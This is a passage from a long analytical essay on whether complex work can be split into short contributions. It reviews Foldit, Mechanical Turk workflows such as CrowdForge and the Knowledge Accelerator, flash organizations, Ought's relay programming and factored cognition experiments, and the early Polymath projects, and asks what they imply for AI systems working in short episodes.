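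Experts still had to narrow about 6,500 molecules to 19. They used software to help and altered many of the molecules along the way. One of the molecules they made attached weakly to VHL, and an X-ray structure showed it positioned much as the player had intended.

Repairing published structures needs less expert attention. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) reports that Foldit players showed promise in a model-building contest against crystallographers, students and software, with a team of players building the most accurate structure. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 poor-quality structures from the public databank, along with the experimental data. Players produced an average of about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. Software grouped similar solutions, refined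 the best 100 against the X-ray data and picked a winner.

Starting from the players' version instead of the published structure gave better overall quality in 43 of the 58 cases. The gains were in chemical realism, such as fewer overlapping atoms. The fit to the X-ray data changed clearly in only eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. Software now checks new solutions every week and selects which to use in an improved public databank, so it does much of the joining and checking that scientists did for the protease.

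Petrides and colleagues conclude that humanity is still science's greatest untapped resource, but their results are more mixed. One player, Galaxie, won 10 of the 58 puzzles, and most winners combined work by hand with automatic tools. But some of the best solutions came from scripts and automatic tools alone, which suggests that software could take over more of the players' work.

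## Paid microtasks for complex work: from CrowdForge to flash organizations

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do very small jobs for money. Workers typically label a picture, spot duplicate entries in a list or transcribe some audio, and each job takes a few seconds to a few minutes. In February 2010, researchers collected descriptions of 13,449 batches of jobs from the site and found that the most common pay was three cents. Whoever posts the work, called the requester, usually knows almost nothing about the people who accept it.

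Many of Foldit's best players stayed for years, while a Mechanical Turk worker may do one job for a requester and never come back. Mechanical Turk is therefore a closer match for an AI system that starts each episode from nothing. But the workers are less isolated than they look. Microsoft's *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions* describes how researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri learned from interviews that workers were sharing tasks, though the platforms' designers had assumed that people mostly worked alone.

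Some larger jobs split easily. The transcription company CastingWords cuts a recording into overlapping segments and pays workers to transcribe them. Other workers check the transcripts, and software stitches them together. The cuts can fall almost anywhere, and the contents of one segment don't affect how another should be transcribed.

An encyclopedia article is harder because somebody has to decide what it covers, keep two people from writing the same paragraph, and make the result read like one piece. On Wikipedia, a small core of committed editors does much of this work, but hardly anyone who is paid three cents for a task would take on that role.

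### An article for about three dollars

In 2011 a Carnegie Mellon University group including Aniket Kittur presented CrowdForge, a system for running complex jobs on Mechanical Turk as workflows. A workflow is a sequence of tasks fixed in advance, with rules for passing results from one to the next. The group borrowed the idea from MapReduce, a method of splitting a big calculation across many computers and then combining the results. They tried CrowdForge on writing short articles about New York City.

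The first stage, partition, splits the job. One worker wrote an outline of the article, a list of headings such as "History" and "Geography". The map stage repeats the same small task for every part, so for each heading several workers each looked up one fact and gave a web address for it. The reduce stage combines the results. For each heading, another worker wrote a paragraph from all the facts collected, and software then put the paragraphs one after another to make the article.

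Researching and writing a whole paragraph for each heading would have been too much work for one worker at these rates, so the group separated fact-finding from writing. The worker who wrote the outline decided the number of sections, and the software posted as many fact-finding tasks as the outline required. A stranger doing one small task therefore did part of the coordinator's job of splitting the work.

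The researchers produced five articles this way. On average, each took 36 tasks, cost $3.26 and was 658 words long. For comparison, they paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone, and these averaged 393 words. Fifteen other workers then rated each article out of five on its use of facts, its spelling and grammar, its structure and how much they liked it. The group-written articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia entry on New York City got 3.95. The group-written articles also varied less in quality, and a smaller share of them were poor.

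This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Thirteen articles about one city is a small sample, and the difference in quality was only just statistically significant. The group articles were also about two thirds longer, which may have impressed the raters, and the ratings didn't measure accuracy. The subject suited the method too, because a paragraph on getting around New York hardly needs to refer to one on its history. An essay that argues for a conclusion would be much harder to assemble from separately written paragraphs. Still, the people who wrote alone earned as much as a whole group and didn't have to coordinate with anyone, yet their articles were no better.

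One of the five articles started from a bad outline, and the problem carried through every later stage. To remedy this, the group tested merging outlines. They asked 20 workers to write outlines for an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, then gave another 20 workers three of these outlines each and asked them to build a new one using only parts of those three. When other workers compared an original outline with a merged one, they preferred the merged one 61 percent of the time. Merging got rid of the worst outlines, and the most popular merged outline won 90 percent of its comparisons, against 74 percent for the most popular original, which was the best that voting, as in Galaxy Zoo, could have selected.

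CrowdForge also produced a table to help an imaginary suburban family choose a car. One worker listed criteria such as safety, another listed cars, and software combined the two lists into an empty table. Some workers looked up facts for each cell, and others condensed those facts into a sentence. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The researchers also offered a single person more than they had paid all these workers together to produce a similar table alone, but nobody did it.

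### Turning a scientific paper into news

The group picked science journalism as the hardest test, partly to learn where the method would fail. They chose a *Science* paper about how social influence makes songs popular and set out to have workers turn it into a newspaper article. Few workers will read a whole academic paper for a small payment, but someone who sees only part of it may miss the point.

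Two professional journalists helped the group decide what the article needed, such as an opening, an account of what the scientists did, and quotes from experts. The group then designed a small workflow for each part. Some took several attempts. At first they gave workers the paper and asked for the most important thing a general reader should know, but this was too big a task. Workers did better with only the abstract, which the scientists had already condensed, along with another paper's abstract and a good news opening for it. The example made the task clearer than instructions could. The group ended up with 11 workflows containing 31 subtasks, and workers made 262 judgements for about $100.

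Four people rated the openings and the descriptions of the research on a seven-point scale: a journalist, the first author of the *Science* paper, a graduate student and one of CrowdForge's developers. Scores for the openings ranged from 1.25 to 6.25, and the best description got only 4.4. The journalist was impressed that 7 of the first 10 openings contained the main point, which takes up a single line of the abstract. The scientist thought that the best attempts weren't totally different from what a leading newspaper would print, but that the worst were pretty bad.

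None of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The scientist conceded that many real reporters had missed it too, and the journalist thought that lay readers might care about it less. The omission is still a problem for anyone hoping to do research this way, because a workflow includes a check for missing findings only if somebody thinks to add one, and a worker who has seen only one extract would struggle to do it.

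CrowdForge's developers acknowledged that the method assumes the work breaks into small, fairly independent pieces and requires the designer to specify each stage beforehand. They also weren't sure how much of each other's work workers should see. A worker who sees the facts others have found can avoid repeating them, but has more to read and may get stuck on the same ideas.

### Asking the workers to plan

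Designing a workflow for every new job takes a lot of effort. In 2012, Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann tried giving that work to crowd workers too, with a system called Turkomatic. The requester described the whole job in ordinary language. A worker who thought a task was too big could break it into smaller ones, which other workers could break up again. Workers did the tasks that were small enough, and others combined the results.

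This was only partly successful without supervision. Quality improved substantially when the requester could watch the plan as it grew, change tasks and solutions, and ask the crowd to redo a piece.

Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, in *Flash Organizations*, blame such failures on missing context. Workers who have to invent new steps often don't know enough about the project to choose the right ones, so their changes can be inconsistent or illogical. Suppose a company wants a guide to its city for new staff. A worker planning the section on transport can't know that most of the staff will cycle, or that somebody else has already put the bus routes under "practical information". The requester, who knows about the cyclists and can see the bus routes, could fix the plan in a minute.

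Turkomatic's requester has roughly the same role as the person in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, who leaves the work and most of the planning to others and intervenes when a step looks wrong. This is much less work than designing the whole workflow, but the requester still has to know what the result is for and monitor the whole process.

### The Knowledge Accelerator

The best evidence that nobody needs to oversee the whole project comes from the Knowledge Accelerator, a later system that Kittur, Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang and Ji Eun Kim presented in 2016. It answers practical questions by combining information from across the web. According to Carnegie Mellon University, one of the questions in the study was how to unclog a bathroom drain.

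Useful advice is scattered over many pages that repeat and contradict each other. In the Knowledge Accelerator, workers find pages, clip out useful passages, sort the clips into topics, write up each topic and edit what others have written. Each worker sees only a small part of the article. *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (Schaffhauser, 2016) describes how a computational system oversees the whole project. The team presented the Knowledge Accelerator together with Alloy, which combines people's judgements with machine learning to sort material into groups.

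Jha (2020), in *The Knowledge Accelerator*, notes that most crowdsourcing projects leave the big picture to a few people, such as Wikipedia's core editors. Hahn and his colleagues tested whether a system could do without such people. Its answers compared well with the top sources on the web, and their quality ratings approached or exceeded those of carefully edited, reputable sources.

CrowdForge had placed its paragraphs end to end, but the Knowledge Accelerator had to reconcile overlapping advice and produce a coherent article. The Knowledge Accelerator's success is evidence that a good synthesis doesn't always need one person who has read everything.

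But the four researchers, not the workers, had designed the overall approach beforehand, deciding what a good answer looks like and in what order people should build one. The same design worked for different questions, since advice about drains and advice about a broken games console can be handled in much the same way. Kim, who worked at Bosch, said the company was extending the system to diagnostic and repair services, where questions also tend to resemble each other.

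The subject matter also helped, because people who had unclogged drains had already written down how they did it. The system had to find, select and arrange their advice. In research, one day's result can make the next day's plan pointless. Nothing the workers found out about drains could have had that effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a fixed design would still work after such a result.

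Developers have since reused crowd workflows, replacing the workers with language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) describes this approach, drawing on 107 papers.

### Skilled teams with a fixed plan

Crowds may have struggled with complex work partly because people who earn three cents a task have little reason to care and may not have the skills. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues at Stanford University hired experts instead, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014). A flash team is a group of freelancers, such as a designer and a programmer, who work through a sequence of linked tasks while software manages the handoffs. The software can bring in more people when a task needs them and pass on unfinished work so that the next person starts early. Flash teams produced design prototypes, an online course and a short animation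 in about half the working time of teams that managed themselves.

Skill alone wasn't enough for less predictable projects. When the Stanford group piloted flash teams on open-ended goals, the teams kept failing. Valentine and colleagues concluded that nobody could fully break down such goals in advance, and that flash teams still worked like assembly lines, with fixed tasks, roles and order.

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018), Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein examined this problem more closely by following 22 workers in six teams, each of which used a workflow for a complex web development project. They analysed chat logs, records of what people did in the system, survey answers and the work itself. Studies like this can show in detail how a workflow hinders people, but six teams are too few to show how often it happens.

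The workflows helped people who had never met coordinate by laying out the tasks and their order. Problems began when something unexpected happened. Reading notes on the study from 1cademy (2021), a website for sharing notes on research, describe two. If somebody dropped out, everyone later in the sequence had to wait for a replacement. And because people worked one after another and had little chance to talk, somebody early in the sequence could make a design decision that didn't suit the later work.

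Workers sometimes saw a better method but couldn't adopt it. 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021) also describes a kind of tunnel vision. The workflow designers had made each step something one person could complete alone, which encouraged workers to think about their own step rather than the finished product. Suppose a web designer hands over a page with a moving map, and the programmer can see that it will load too slowly on a phone. In most offices, they would talk briefly and drop the map. In a strict workflow, the programmer's task is to build the page as designed, and the designer has probably left the project.

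For a research project, this may be a bigger problem than unskilled workers. A more capable AI would do its own step better, but recognizing that the plan is wrong won't help much if its instructions don't allow it to be changed.

The title of the study is a stronger claim than six teams can support. Retelny and her co-authors argue that all sufficiently complex work needs changes that nobody can foresee, and that a fixed workflow can't allow for them. The first claim, which they take from earlier research on organizations, is plausible. The second depends on how rigid the workflow is, because a designer can include a step for changing direction. Mechanical Novel did this for short stories written on Mechanical Turk. Workers repeatedly chose a broad goal for improving the draft and then turned it into small editing tasks. Their stories were better than those from a workflow in which workers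 just kept revising. Short stories are a modest test, but the result suggests that a fixed workflow can leave some room for new goals.

1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists the study's suggestions for existing platforms, which include a panic button for workers who think the task design needs changing. Workers could also send a task back to an earlier stage, and the platform would tell them how the whole workflow fits together. Each of these gives workers some of the context or influence that the workflow had taken away. The list also includes hiring project managers to respond to the panic button, which wouldn't do much good without them.

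### Crowds with managers

By then the Stanford group had built an alternative. In a set of slides, Bernstein (2017) argued that the source of crowdsourcing's power also keeps it from open-ended goals, and proposed structuring crowds like organizations. The model was a film crew, where a camera operator and a sound engineer who have never met can work together on the first morning because each knows what the other's job involves.

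In a flash organization, each role, such as "Android developer", belongs to a team. A team can have its own lead, and one leader is in charge of the whole organization. Software called Foundry fills the roles from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It emails people who have already passed a test task and gives the job to the first qualified person who accepts. Hiring this way took a median of 14 minutes, compared with 15 hours when a leader chose someone by hand.

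Anybody in the organization can also propose a change to the plan. The method comes from software development, where programmers edit a copy of the code and then ask a colleague to approve the changes. A worker copies the current plan, with all its roles, teams and tasks, and edits the copy. Foundry highlights the differences and sends them to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects them. If that person accepts the changes, Foundry updates the official plan, hires any new people needed and notifies the members.

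Valentine and colleagues gave three outside leaders a budget and six weeks each. None of the leaders was an expert in crowd work.

A medical student wanted an app that would let ambulance crews send details of an injured patient ahead to the hospital. The student first hired an Android developer, who drew up a plan and became the leader in practice. The app developers soon needed a server to store the data before they could continue, so the student hired three more programmers. Tests of an early version with local users showed that the app needed a redesign to handle the most serious injuries. The student sketched new screens, and the team leads turned the sketches into 15 new tasks. Nobody on Upwork knew American medical privacy law, so the student paid a security engineer in Egypt to learn it.

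The second project was a card game called True Story, in which each card prompts players to tell a story from their lives. Its makers hired twelve poets to write short verses for the cards, then realised that they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet to review and revise the verses. With a week to go, they decided to add an app and a website for recording the stories, which required more than 50 changes to the plan.

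An employee at the consulting firm Accenture led the third project, a website for planning workshops with clients. It began with only vague requirements. One programmer struggled to plan his team's work, so the leader asked him to return to coding and put another member in charge. The leader disliked one designer's drafts, but the designer turned out to be good at leading people and became head of the design team. Later the project looked likely to exceed its budget and miss its deadline, so the teams settled for a less ambitious version.

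All three organizations finished within the six weeks. Together they employed 93 people, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The ambulance app cost $46,191, the Accenture website $36,604 and the card game $6,650. The leaders were satisfied, and three independent experts judged the products acceptable, meaning that the products met their goals and were at least average for their kind. The study did not compare the organizations with an ordinary company or another way of organizing a crowd. It was meant to show that this kind of organization is possible, and it did. Accenture also helped to fund the research.

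The plans changed constantly, with 566 approved or proposed edits across the three projects. Team leads made 68 percent of them. Valentine and colleagues attribute another 22 percent to ordinary team members and 9 percent to the leaders at the top, but their figures for the separate projects add up to 9 percent for members and 22 percent for top leaders. By the project figures, people responsible for all or a large part of a project made about nine tenths of the changes, and ordinary workers made the rest.

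Some workers wished the leaders had planned more carefully and changed things less often. When the work came down to fixing bugs, people found little use in updating the plan, so they talked to each other and fixed them.

It is also doubtful whether these were still short contributions. The median task took three hours, compared with ten minutes in the relay programming experiments, and the average worker put in about 35 hours. Although Foundry made it almost effortless to hire a new person for every task, leaders tended to rehire people who already knew the project, because they didn't need to be introduced to it.

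### Planning ahead or managing along the way

In CrowdForge and the Knowledge Accelerator, researchers did most of the coordination through their design, before any worker arrived. This is easy to overlook because a price of $3.26 per article covers the workers' pay but not the researchers' design time. In a flash organization, the leader and team leads coordinated during the work. Most of them were paid workers, so the bill includes at least part of the cost of coordination.

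Designing the whole workflow in advance makes sense if the same kind of job will recur often. Once a workflow exists for New York, using it for Chicago costs about three dollars more. For a one-off job, designing the workflow can easily take more effort than doing the work, as the science journalism test suggests. Two journalists and a team of researchers worked out a process with 31 subtasks, some of which took several attempts, and it produced only the parts of one newspaper article. The next paper might have gone faster, but only if it had a similar structure.

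Some alignment research is repetitive in this way. To run a standard set of tests on each new model, for example, a person could design the workflow once and have AIs carry it out in short episodes. Finding out why a model has started to behave strangely is more like building the ambulance app, where the first users to try it changed what everyone had to do next. For that kind of problem, the evidence from paid crowds favours having somebody who follows the work and can change the plan. In the three flash organizations, a handful of people did this for weeks.

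Software already does part of this managing and will probably do more. In *Leading the Future of Work*, Valentine and Bernstein later recommended using AI to help recruit the right people for a flash team and then to adapt and manage it. An AI that replaced the team leads entirely would need to know what the project had tried and why the plan had changed, so it would have to either run for weeks or read a very good record.

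## Relay programming: ten minutes per person

In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns solving mathematical puzzles. A player opened a problem that strangers had been working on, read their notes and code, made what progress they could and left everything for the next player. Unlike the flash organizations, a relay had no leader who remembered why the plan had changed, so players had to rely on the notes.

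Of the six human efforts, the relay most resembles an AI working in short episodes. Players began with no memory of the problem and had to stop after ten minutes. They could look at everything earlier players had left, but often didn't have time to take it all in. An AI that starts each episode by reading a project's files is in much the same position.

### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organization, ran the relay as part of its work on factored cognition. The hypothesis is that people can keep splitting a complex thinking task until every piece is self-contained. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who doesn't even know that it concerns physics should be able to solve each piece. This is more demanding than the work of most teams, where everybody at least knows what the team is working on.

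The idea grew out of the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano looks for a way to turn a weak question-answering system, A, into a better one by consulting A many times. Suppose A can't say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask A how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. In the full scheme, developers would train a new AI to match the answers that the person and A produce together, put it in A's place and repeat the process.

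Christiano suggested studying this with people first, by taking a person who thinks for an hour and organizing many such hours into something more capable. The same essay illustrates an obstacle with many copies of somebody who has never learned calculus, each lasting one day, who try to write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short for any copy to learn the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies that each lack it, and they would still have to explain relativity correctly.

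Christiano keeps the pieces short because his scheme starts from a small unit of thinking that people can demonstrate and trust, and it is much easier to record thousands of people thinking for ten minutes than for ten years. Carlsmith's reason was to have AIs that care only about the current episode, but both proposals need short pieces to add up to difficult work.

Ought co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller gave another reason in a 2018 talk. If each contributor works for about 15 minutes and sees only one question, anything that builds up over time has to be in the record, where an overseer can look for it. He expected the most trouble with problems that people normally need time to learn the background for, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. He later stressed that factored cognition is a research question, not in itself an alignment method.

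### The game

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought Christiano's idea would make a good game and described one in 2017. The organizer emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to reply with a message for the second player. New players continue in this way until someone solves the problem.

Shlegeris's sample problem was about cubes. The digits of 41063625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to make two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. Shlegeris didn't expect to get far with this in ten minutes but was 75 percent confident of solving it in five hours.

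The first player might just list three possible approaches and leave four jobs for later players. Three of the jobs are to investigate one approach each and summarize how promising it looks, and the fourth is to read the summaries and pick an approach. Shlegeris guessed that building the visible part of an app this way would take less than twice as long as usual, because the next step is often obvious. But translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools might be impossible in ten-minute pieces, however many people tried.

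### Four problems out of forty

Ben Goldhaber wrote software for the game and ran it for Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player got only the problem, while later players also got a shared document with notes and an editor with the code so far. A relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could check.

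The 103 players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

This result was better than it sounds, because many relays stopped before they had used much more time than a single programmer would have. In December 2018 Ought had counted 281 sessions, an average of seven per problem, or about 70 minutes. One of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five sessions. A relay on a problem called "A Scoop of Blancmange" also came within 0.00000001 of the right answer after 13 attempts, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

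Relay players spent 30, 40, 70 and 100 minutes on four problems with estimated solo times of 27, 24, 30 and 60 minutes. Their total was 240 minutes, 1.7 times the 141 that one person might have needed. But Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment, warned against comparing relay and solo times directly, because most of the problems they listed remained unsolved and would have needed longer. They hadn't made a rigorous comparison, and concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at these puzzles when working in a relay.

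Ought noted that some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, so it is also hard to tell which failures came from dividing the work.

### A one-line bug and a ten-page document

The longest relay had 41 players, who spent a total of almost seven hours on a problem called "Pandigital Step Numbers". The task was to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players made substantial progress, but one line of their program was wrong. The program recorded which digits a number had used, and this line marked the first digit as unused. The program would therefore treat a number such as 9876543210, which has a 9 only at the start, as having no 9.

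The bug was still in the code when the last player took over, and it is probably why the players didn't get the answer. To find it, someone had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program within ten minutes. Project Euler checks only the final answer, so relay players couldn't use it to find out which parts of the inherited code worked. In Foldit, by contrast, a player who took over a stranger's protein could see at once whether a change had raised the score.

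One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific task. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

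Players invented ways to make the notes quicker to use, such as putting labels in square brackets and crossing out dead ends so that newcomers could decide what to skip. In one relay, on a problem about prime triples, the document became so messy that players spent several rounds cleaning it up and working out what to do next. At least one group wrote down a rule that some players should only organize the notes.

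Ought believed that three habits helped: simplifying the material for the next player, writing tests for parts of the solution, and keeping a task list that showed which jobs were ready to start. A good test might have caught the bug in the 41-player relay. But players usually needed several attempts before they started preparing for the next person rather than trying to make as much progress as possible themselves. Most of the 103 players worked on only a few problems, so many probably never learned to do this.

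### Wentworth's reading and Goldhaber's

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later treated the relay as a clear failure. A participant had told Wentworth that players spent their sessions catching up and repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole problem in one go. Supposedly the same person usually did this. Wentworth thought people had completely failed to split the problems up, as anyone who had seen real companies at work would expect.

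Rohin Shah had predicted something similar before anyone played. He expected the cube problem to take at least 50 times as long in a relay, which would require more than 1,500 players. A 45-minute problem seemed more feasible to him, but he found it plausible that the fifth player would read the question and solve it without using the first four players' notes.

If some of the four solutions came about this way, they are evidence that a large pool contains a few fast solvers, not that people can divide up a problem. This can't explain all four, because the three players who solved "Prize Strings" did build on each other's work. Wentworth also got the account second-hand, and he presented the essay as a deliberately uncharitable rant that went further than his considered opinion.

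Goldhaber concluded much less from the results. The groups found the problems hard, but that could have been because of the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software, so he didn't think the results showed much about factored cognition.

Goldhaber's caution about the hypothesis seems right, since a relay doesn't force players to create self-contained pieces, and most players had little practice. Wentworth's view is better supported as a claim about what happens when a developer only gives a series of newcomers a shared document and a time limit. Those players mostly failed at puzzles that one competent programmer could finish in a morning. Ought began running relays with small regular teams to address some of these problems, but then dropped the project.

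### The cost of catching up

A simple model shows how much catch-up cost can matter. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it against the relay. Suppose a problem needs W minutes of useful work, sessions last T minutes, and each player spends the first c minutes understanding what others have done. Every session then adds T − c useful minutes, so the problem takes W/(T − c) sessions. The total time in minutes is

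W × T/(T − c).

Suppose a problem needs an hour of useful work, and each player spends four minutes of a ten-minute session catching up. Each player then contributes six minutes, so the problem takes ten sessions, or 100 minutes. As the catch-up time c approaches the session length T, the total grows without limit. The table shows this growth for the same hour of work.

| Catch-up cost per session | Total with 10-minute sessions | Total with 30-minute sessions |
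|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 75 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 100 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 150 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 300 minutes | 82 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 600 minutes | 86 minutes |

If the catch-up time c reaches ten minutes, a relay with ten-minute turns never finishes, which is roughly what happened to the player with the ten-page document. Half-hour sessions could accommodate the same catch-up time fairly easily.

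In practice c wouldn't stay the same, because each player adds notes that the next one has to read. Suppose the first player spends one minute reading, the second two, the third three, and so on. Their useful minutes are 9, 8, 7 and so on down to zero, which add up to only 45, so the relay would never complete an hour's work, no matter how many people joined. If reading time grew by half a minute per session instead, the relay would finish in its ninth session.

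Tidying the notes can rescue the slower relay. Suppose the sixth player adds nothing to the solution but rewrites the notes so that the next player again needs only one minute to catch up. This uses up a whole session, but the relay now finishes in its tenth session. Handover notes between AI sessions serve the same purpose. However, the person tidying up also has only ten minutes, and may throw out the detail that would have exposed a bug.

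The model also assumes that useful minutes add up. But two players who repeat the same failed idea add nothing, and some insights may need half an hour of unbroken thought.

### When someone prepares the pieces

*A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022) made the kind of comparison that the relay lacked. Its 28 developers programmed parts of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone with their usual tools. The other half worked in two groups of seven on tasks limited to 15 minutes, each about a single function. A developer found something the function should do but didn't yet, wrote a test for it and then wrote the code. Others reviewed the result.

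The developers in the groups finished their first task after 44 minutes on average, including the tutorial, while those working alone took 164. That gap partly reflects the size of the tasks, because a first short task had about seven lines of code and a first ordinary one had 51. The groups completed 1.2 working features per person per hour, against 1.6 for developers working alone. Some of this difference came from people redoing each other's work, since only 54 percent of the submitted code remained at the end. Reviewers found no significant difference in quality.

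A loss of 25 percent is mild, and seven people working at once still produced more than five times as much as one. There were only two groups, though, and the people working alone had to use a remote connection, which may have slowed them down.

Unlike in the relay, somebody had prepared the pieces beforehand. Every function already had a description, so a newcomer could tell what it was for. Aghayi and LaToza didn't measure the effort of preparing the tasks, so the 25 percent figure leaves out some of the work, just as CrowdForge's price per article did.

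*How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask* (Saito, Iimura and colleagues, 2024) describes two commercial projects in which 17 professional engineers did small programming tasks without any contact with one another. Almost all the tasks took less than about two hours. But each project also had two or three employees working on it full-time, who prepared the work by designing the system and writing a specification for every task. They also wrote 44 percent of the code in the larger project and 29 percent in the other. So even in ordinary commercial software, the short tasks covered only part of the job and relied on people who knew the whole system.

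### Trees of questions

While Goldhaber ran the relay, Ought was testing a stricter version of factored cognition with software called Mosaic. Someone who received a question could answer it or break it into smaller questions for other people. Each person saw only a small part of the resulting tree of questions, a restriction the relay did not have.

Reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece, and the time limit may have made the task harder. Assigning the pieces was more work than a human manager could easily handle, so Ought wrote a program to do it. Ought was fairly confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, but doubted that these questions tested the hardest part of factored cognition.

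Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the judging of answers. Splitting up any interesting task had required an extremely large tree of subtasks, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one. In the new setup, a judge had to decide between two answers to a question about a music review but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other was trying to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and a new judge then had to decide which expert had answered each of those honestly.

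These trees also grew too large. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, as Blue Fuse had among Foldit's players. But the strategies tended to work only for this game's rules and this set of reviews. Although participants could do short pieces of work, finding a good way to divide the work required sustained effort. Ought concluded that a few people had to spend concentrated time on the problem, "not intermittent time here and there", and gave the job to its own staff.

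### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next experiment, Ought used smaller trees that experts had built in advance. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best argument for the claim, even if it was false, and another expert chose quotes to rebut it.

Judges saw the argument at one of three depths. At depth 0 they saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw short quotes for and against it. At depth 2 the argument had several smaller claims, each with its own quotes. Different judges assessed different steps without seeing the rest. The method accepted a claim only if every step of its argument seemed likely enough to hold.

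Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees. The judges were right 55 percent of the time at depth 0, 65 percent at depth 1 and 69 percent at depth 2. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the judges got some information from the arguments.

These figures are favourable because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, with separate settings for each depth. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of rule strongly affected accuracy. Two other settings reduced accuracy at depth 2 to 59 and 55 percent. Ought also found no clear difference between depths 1 and 2. Even the best settings produced 34 correct verdicts at depth 2 and 33 at depth 1.

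Ought had picked settings that would let few false claims through. At depth 2, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. That might be acceptable for a safety check, where a wrong approval can do more damage than a wrong rejection, but research done this way would throw out more than half of the good results.

Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and anyone who read the whole review could tell, since one of them had finished college. But the clues were scattered, and the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters of text.

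Sometimes an expert couldn't point out a flaw in an argument because there was no sentence to quote against it. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. In fact, the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing expert had nothing in the review to quote that would reveal it. CrowdForge's workers had a similar difficulty when they left an important finding out of their news stories.

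A judge could also reject a true claim. A reviewer may take a whole paragraph to make it clear that a film is good by describing its scenes, without ever saying so. Each sentence alone is weak evidence, so a judge who sees only two of them has little reason to accept the claim.

Ought listed several other weaknesses, including that its own staff had written both the claims and the arguments, and that some judges had seen more than one step of the same tree. It expected larger trees and fuller rebuttals to help, and hoped that people would one day judge claims about whole collections of books this way. But it hadn't shown that deeper trees were better, and it soon turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that also splits up tasks.

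## The Polymath projects: research mathematics in blog comments

Most of Ought's relay players took over problems they had never seen. The Polymath projects also relied on short contributions, but the people who wrote them usually knew the subject and kept following the work. They discussed open research problems in the comments of a few blogs, where anyone could read and join in.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, proposed the idea on his blog in January 2009, prompted by an essay about doing science online by the physicist Michael Nielsen. Large groups had already shared out some mathematical work, such as the search for a new largest known prime, in which thousands of PCs can each test different numbers. In *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Nielsen quotes Gowers as asking instead about a problem that "does not naturally split up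 into a vast number of subtasks".

### Gowers's rules

Gowers began with twelve ground rules and soon had fifteen, according to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*. As *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* summarises them, a comment should be short and clear and contain one idea, or just the germ of one. Incomplete thoughts were especially welcome, and technical work should wait until the project clearly needed it. Gowers also asked people not to post anything they had to go away and calculate on paper, because he wanted everyone to show their thinking as it happened.

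A mathematician might normally spend a week on an idea before mentioning it to anyone, but on the blog, someone who already knew why the idea would fail could say so within minutes.

The ban on private work was meant to keep the thinking short as well as the comments, but it didn't last. Barany calls it more a guiding principle than a strictly followed rule. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, written for later projects, allow long private work if the person announces it and reports back. According to these rules, deep thought or heavy computation away from the blog will sometimes be the best way forward, especially late in a project.

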